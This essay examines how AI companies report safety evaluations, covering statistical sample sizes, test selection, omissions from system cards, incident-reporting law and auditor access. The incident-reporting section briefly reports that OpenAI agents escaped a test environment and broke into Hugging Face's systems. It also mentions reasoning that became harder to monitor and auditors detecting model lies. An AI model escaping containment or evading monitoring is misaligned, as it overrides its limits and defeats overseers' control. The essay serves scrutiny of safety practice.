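Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots problems in laboratory protocols. Only Google gave confidence intervals for its results. That is still better than the 13 robotics papers Arkhangelskiy reviewed, none of which gave an interval.

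OpenAI has since used significance tests. Its *GPT-5.6 August Update* reports that the new model performs "comparably (i.e., no statistically significant difference)" to the previous ChatGPT model in most categories of disallowed content. As with the robot policies that STEP could not separate, the lack of a significant difference may only mean that the test was too small. A company would need about 1,140 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4%, by the sample-size formula used earlier for robots.

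### Choosing the test and the comparison

OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. This suggests that o3 was no more dangerous than o1 in this respect, but SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later found a gap between them on a harder version, in which they had to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

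The easier version may have hidden the improvement because both models had already reached the highest score it could usefully measure. OpenAI had an innocent reason for using it, because SecureBio published its recommendation for the harder version only after the o3 report. OpenAI also clearly explained a similar change to another test. Even so, a reader of the o3 report could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about virology.

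Google's report had a problem closer to the weak baselines in machine learning papers. It compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, so readers could see that the new model was somewhat better but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. (On the virology test, the experts had taken the harder version, which makes the model look better by comparison.)

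A company can also choose tests that make its model look bad. In the system card for *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI says it built some tests around cases its existing models handled poorly, and ran them without the additional safeguards in its products. It warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic."

Building a test from an older model's failures raises the absolute failure rate but can make a new model look better than it is in a comparison. Suppose two models each mishandle 5% of requests, but never the same ones. On a test made up only of the older model's failures, the older model fails every time and the newer one never does, although they are equally safe. Real tests will be less lopsided, because models share many weaknesses and their answers vary.

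Some selection happens when a lab chooses which risks to test. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight companies, reports that Anthropic concentrated on biological risks for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and that neither it nor outside testers evaluated chemical risks. A good result in biology is little evidence about chemistry, even if Anthropic chose its focus because it judged biological weapons the greater danger.

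Tests also change from one model to the next. In the August update, OpenAI warns readers generally not to compare its scores with those in earlier system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. It therefore includes new results for older models in the same table. Readers can compare those results fairly, but they can't plot a reliable trend by copying numbers from successive cards.

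Anthropic sometimes bases a safety claim on its assessment of an earlier model. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions), and that Opus 5 has no new concerning properties. This approach saves work and is reasonable if the first assessment was sound, but any excess optimism about Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5.

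### What the documents leave out

Robot makers publish videos of their best takes, but none of the three 2025 reports included a sample question from the tests that Reed and colleagues examined. Without one, a reader of Anthropic's report can't tell whether the 33 questions on bioweapons required simple facts or difficult planning. Companies may worry that a sample question would help an attacker or end up in a model's training data. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question per test, with sensitive details such as the pathogen's name removed.

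The companies did not specify in any of the reports what combination of results would have changed their conclusions, though Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests and OpenAI used thresholds internally. Reed and colleagues want companies to announce in advance what evidence would suggest a substantially higher risk, while remaining free to change their minds. This is a weak form of preregistration, a practice that machine learning researchers have not widely adopted.

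The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues more broadly that the companies usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, mean that a model is safe.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some of these results depend on Anthropic's internal software, large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use. Simula found similar practices across the industry, but it also found that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google about model comparisons and about whether test questions had leaked into the training data.

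*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan and Klyman, 2025) likewise found that companies tend to disclose their tests but are less open about methods and the role of outsiders. The index's average score fell from 58 to 40, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). An average can fall because the questions get harder or because less open companies join the list, so the drop doesn't prove that any one company became more secretive.

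Products built on the models get even less coverage. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of AI agents in which only four had their own system cards. An agent's tools and memory can cause failures that a test of the underlying model would miss.

None of these audits can establish whether companies hold back bad results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a system that organises published test results, covers only the public record, so unpublished tests don't appear in it. The audits of robotics papers have the same limitation.

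### Thirty thousand trials

Small samples are a bigger problem for safety claims because people use a model so many times. The makers of a robot policy will be very pleased if it fails only once in 10,000 trials, but an AI agent that deletes a customer's files once in 10,000 tasks will do so about 1,000 times a day if it handles ten million tasks a day.

The earlier formula for a test with no failures gives the number of trials needed to rule out a failure rate *p* with 95% confidence:

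n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without a failure | Failures in ten million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 10 |

Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,400 with one. A company that ran 1,000 trials of a model with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

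Published tests are often far smaller. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a study of advice from language models, no failures in 65 responses from one model still leaves an upper bound of 5.6% on the failure rate. (The study uses a slightly different formula from the one above, which gives 4.5%.) The study does at least report the bound.

Thirty thousand robot trials at a minute each would take 500 hours, whereas a company can run short trials of a language model in parallel. Long tasks are more expensive, and it is harder to make trials independent than to run many of them. If testers run 300 situations 100 times each, they have 30,000 trials but only 300 situations. If a failure depends on the situation and never occurs in these trials, the results show only that no more than about 1% of such situations cause it.

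Testers can find rare failures faster by deliberately searching for them, as OpenAI did when it built tests from cases its models had handled badly. But this doesn't show how often a model fails in ordinary use, so a company also needs random samples.

Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded the limitations section to acknowledge that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings."

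### Did companies inherit these habits?

Two fields can have the same gap in their reports for different reasons:

| Habit | In research | In safety reports | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing denominators | 19 of 89 papers on robot hands gave no number of trials | Some reports omitted the number of questions | Few, if the test is public |
| No confidence intervals | None in 13 prominent robotics papers | In one of three reports on the virology test | Few |
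| Selected tests | 53 of 60 papers on a slow type of model did not compare its speed | No chemical tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A judgement about which risk is greater |
| Changed tests | Versions of one baseline scored from 205 to 1,939 points | An easier virology test found no gain, and a harder one did | The harder version came out later |
| Showcase examples | Videos of one good take | No sample questions in three reports | Fear of helping attackers |
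| Unpublished negative results | No purely negative abstracts among 232 | Unknown | Trade secrets, security or legal advice |

The first two habits are the most likely to have carried over. A company could report confidence intervals without revealing any secrets, and machine learning papers usually omit them too. But none of the audits traced the habit from machine learning research to safety claims, for example by interviewing the people who write system cards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues suggest only that the flaws "may relate to existing issues in machine learning."

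The companies' performance claims are closer to research habits. McCaslin and colleagues cite companies that tested several versions of a model to do well on a particular benchmark, or compared their model with a competitor's outdated scores. These practices resemble the best-of-ten results and weak baselines in academic papers, but the examples concern general ability, not safety.

Missing details about elicitation may look like a student forgetting to report her number of trials, but they probably have a different cause. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may leave these details out because they could help attackers or are commercially valuable.

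A checklist could help show why companies omit information. A reminder should fix omissions made out of habit, but companies will still leave out what they want to keep secret. Comparing a company's reports from before and after it adopts STREAM would be an easy way to find out, although other pressures on the company could change at the same time.

The habit of drawing claims about the world from test scores may also come from research. In *Dead Zone of Accountability*, Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) argue that machine learning researchers treat benchmark scores as enough to support claims about practical benefits, and that nobody holds them to account when the benefits fail to appear. The forum post makes a very similar complaint about safety reports. However, Kou and colleagues don't count cases to support their argument. People in many other fields also read too much into test scores, so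 the habit may not come from machine learning research.

### Do companies have more reason to disclose failures?

Some system cards report that a new model is worse than earlier ones in an important way, which few researchers would be likely to say about their own new method. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 posed "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models." According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026), OpenAI's card for that model reports that its reasoning had become harder to monitor.

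Long documents can disclose failures but make them hard to find. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, mentions that Anthropic's card is more than 200 pages long, "as per usual". Specialists may welcome the detail, but most readers will read only the summary.

Outside tests expose more when the tester can publish the results. SecureBio had access to two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026, with the filters on biological content turned off. It reported that the model beat every human expert score on its knowledge tests, but that results on longer tasks were less conclusive. By contrast, an academic reviewer of a robotics paper almost never gets to test the robot before the paper comes out.

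Government tests may reveal failures to officials but not to the public. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the US Commerce Department test models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). But in August, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models. By November, officials at the department's testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the centre's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

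Legal and commercial consequences can encourage or discourage candid safety reporting. A company that makes a false safety claim may lose customers or face a lawsuit, whereas an academic whose method fails in practice usually loses nothing. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This should discourage outright lies, but it could also encourage vague claims that nobody can prove wrong. Engineers can use a detailed record of failures, but so can a lawyer suing the company.

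### Duties to report incidents

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, violations of fundamental rights, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. A failure that someone stops before it causes any of these may not count as a serious incident.

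SB 53 requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the definition as narrow because it centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from what a model does outside an evaluation. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues say this did not trigger the duty to report.

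Reporting rules based on the amount of harm miss many failures that engineers could learn from. An AI company's list of critical incidents could be as incomplete as a repair log that covers only robots sent back to the workshop. A legal duty to report can also give a company a reason to classify a borderline case as minor, although the risk of a penalty if investigators disagree discourages this.

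### What could auditors see?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord had no dates at first, but in December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to a timetable, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

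By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The companies have no deadline for finishing an audit and no dated commitment to publish one.

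An auditor with enough access could see most of what a system card leaves out: transcripts of discarded trials, tests the company ran but did not report, and how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. She could also examine the model's internal activity.

Goyal and colleagues measured how much that last kind of access helps. They trained small programs to audit models, and varied each auditor's size, how much of the model it could see and how many questions it could ask. Access to the model's internal layers helped most in catching a developer who sometimes passed off the model's response to one question as its response to another. Seeing one internal layer was crucial for detecting lies by four language models, but seeing more layers added little. Asking more questions and using a larger auditor mattered more than access for measuring whether a model treated two groups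 of people equally.

The models in the cheating and fairness tasks were tiny, so the results may not hold for frontier models. The experiment also didn't test access to company records. The log might show that somebody had repeated trial 17, which looking inside a model wouldn't reveal.

Auditors may get only limited access. After the Hugging Face breach, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. They could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

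Control over what outside evaluators publish may matter as much as their access. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators into their companies, and an open letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

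The companies reasonably fear that evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival, but the same information can be essential for judging a model's risk. One proposal was for company staff to observe the evaluators at work, which might protect secrets but could also discourage employees from talking openly. The companies also choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator who wants more work has a reason to be lenient.

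An auditor could still check whether a company's system card leaves out safety tests, without publishing any secrets. Suppose 5% of the company's tests never reached the card. If she picked 59 tests at random from the company's log and looked for each one in the card, she would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. She could then ask why, and publish the number of missing tests without describing them. This works only if the log is complete, because she can't pick a test that nobody recorded.
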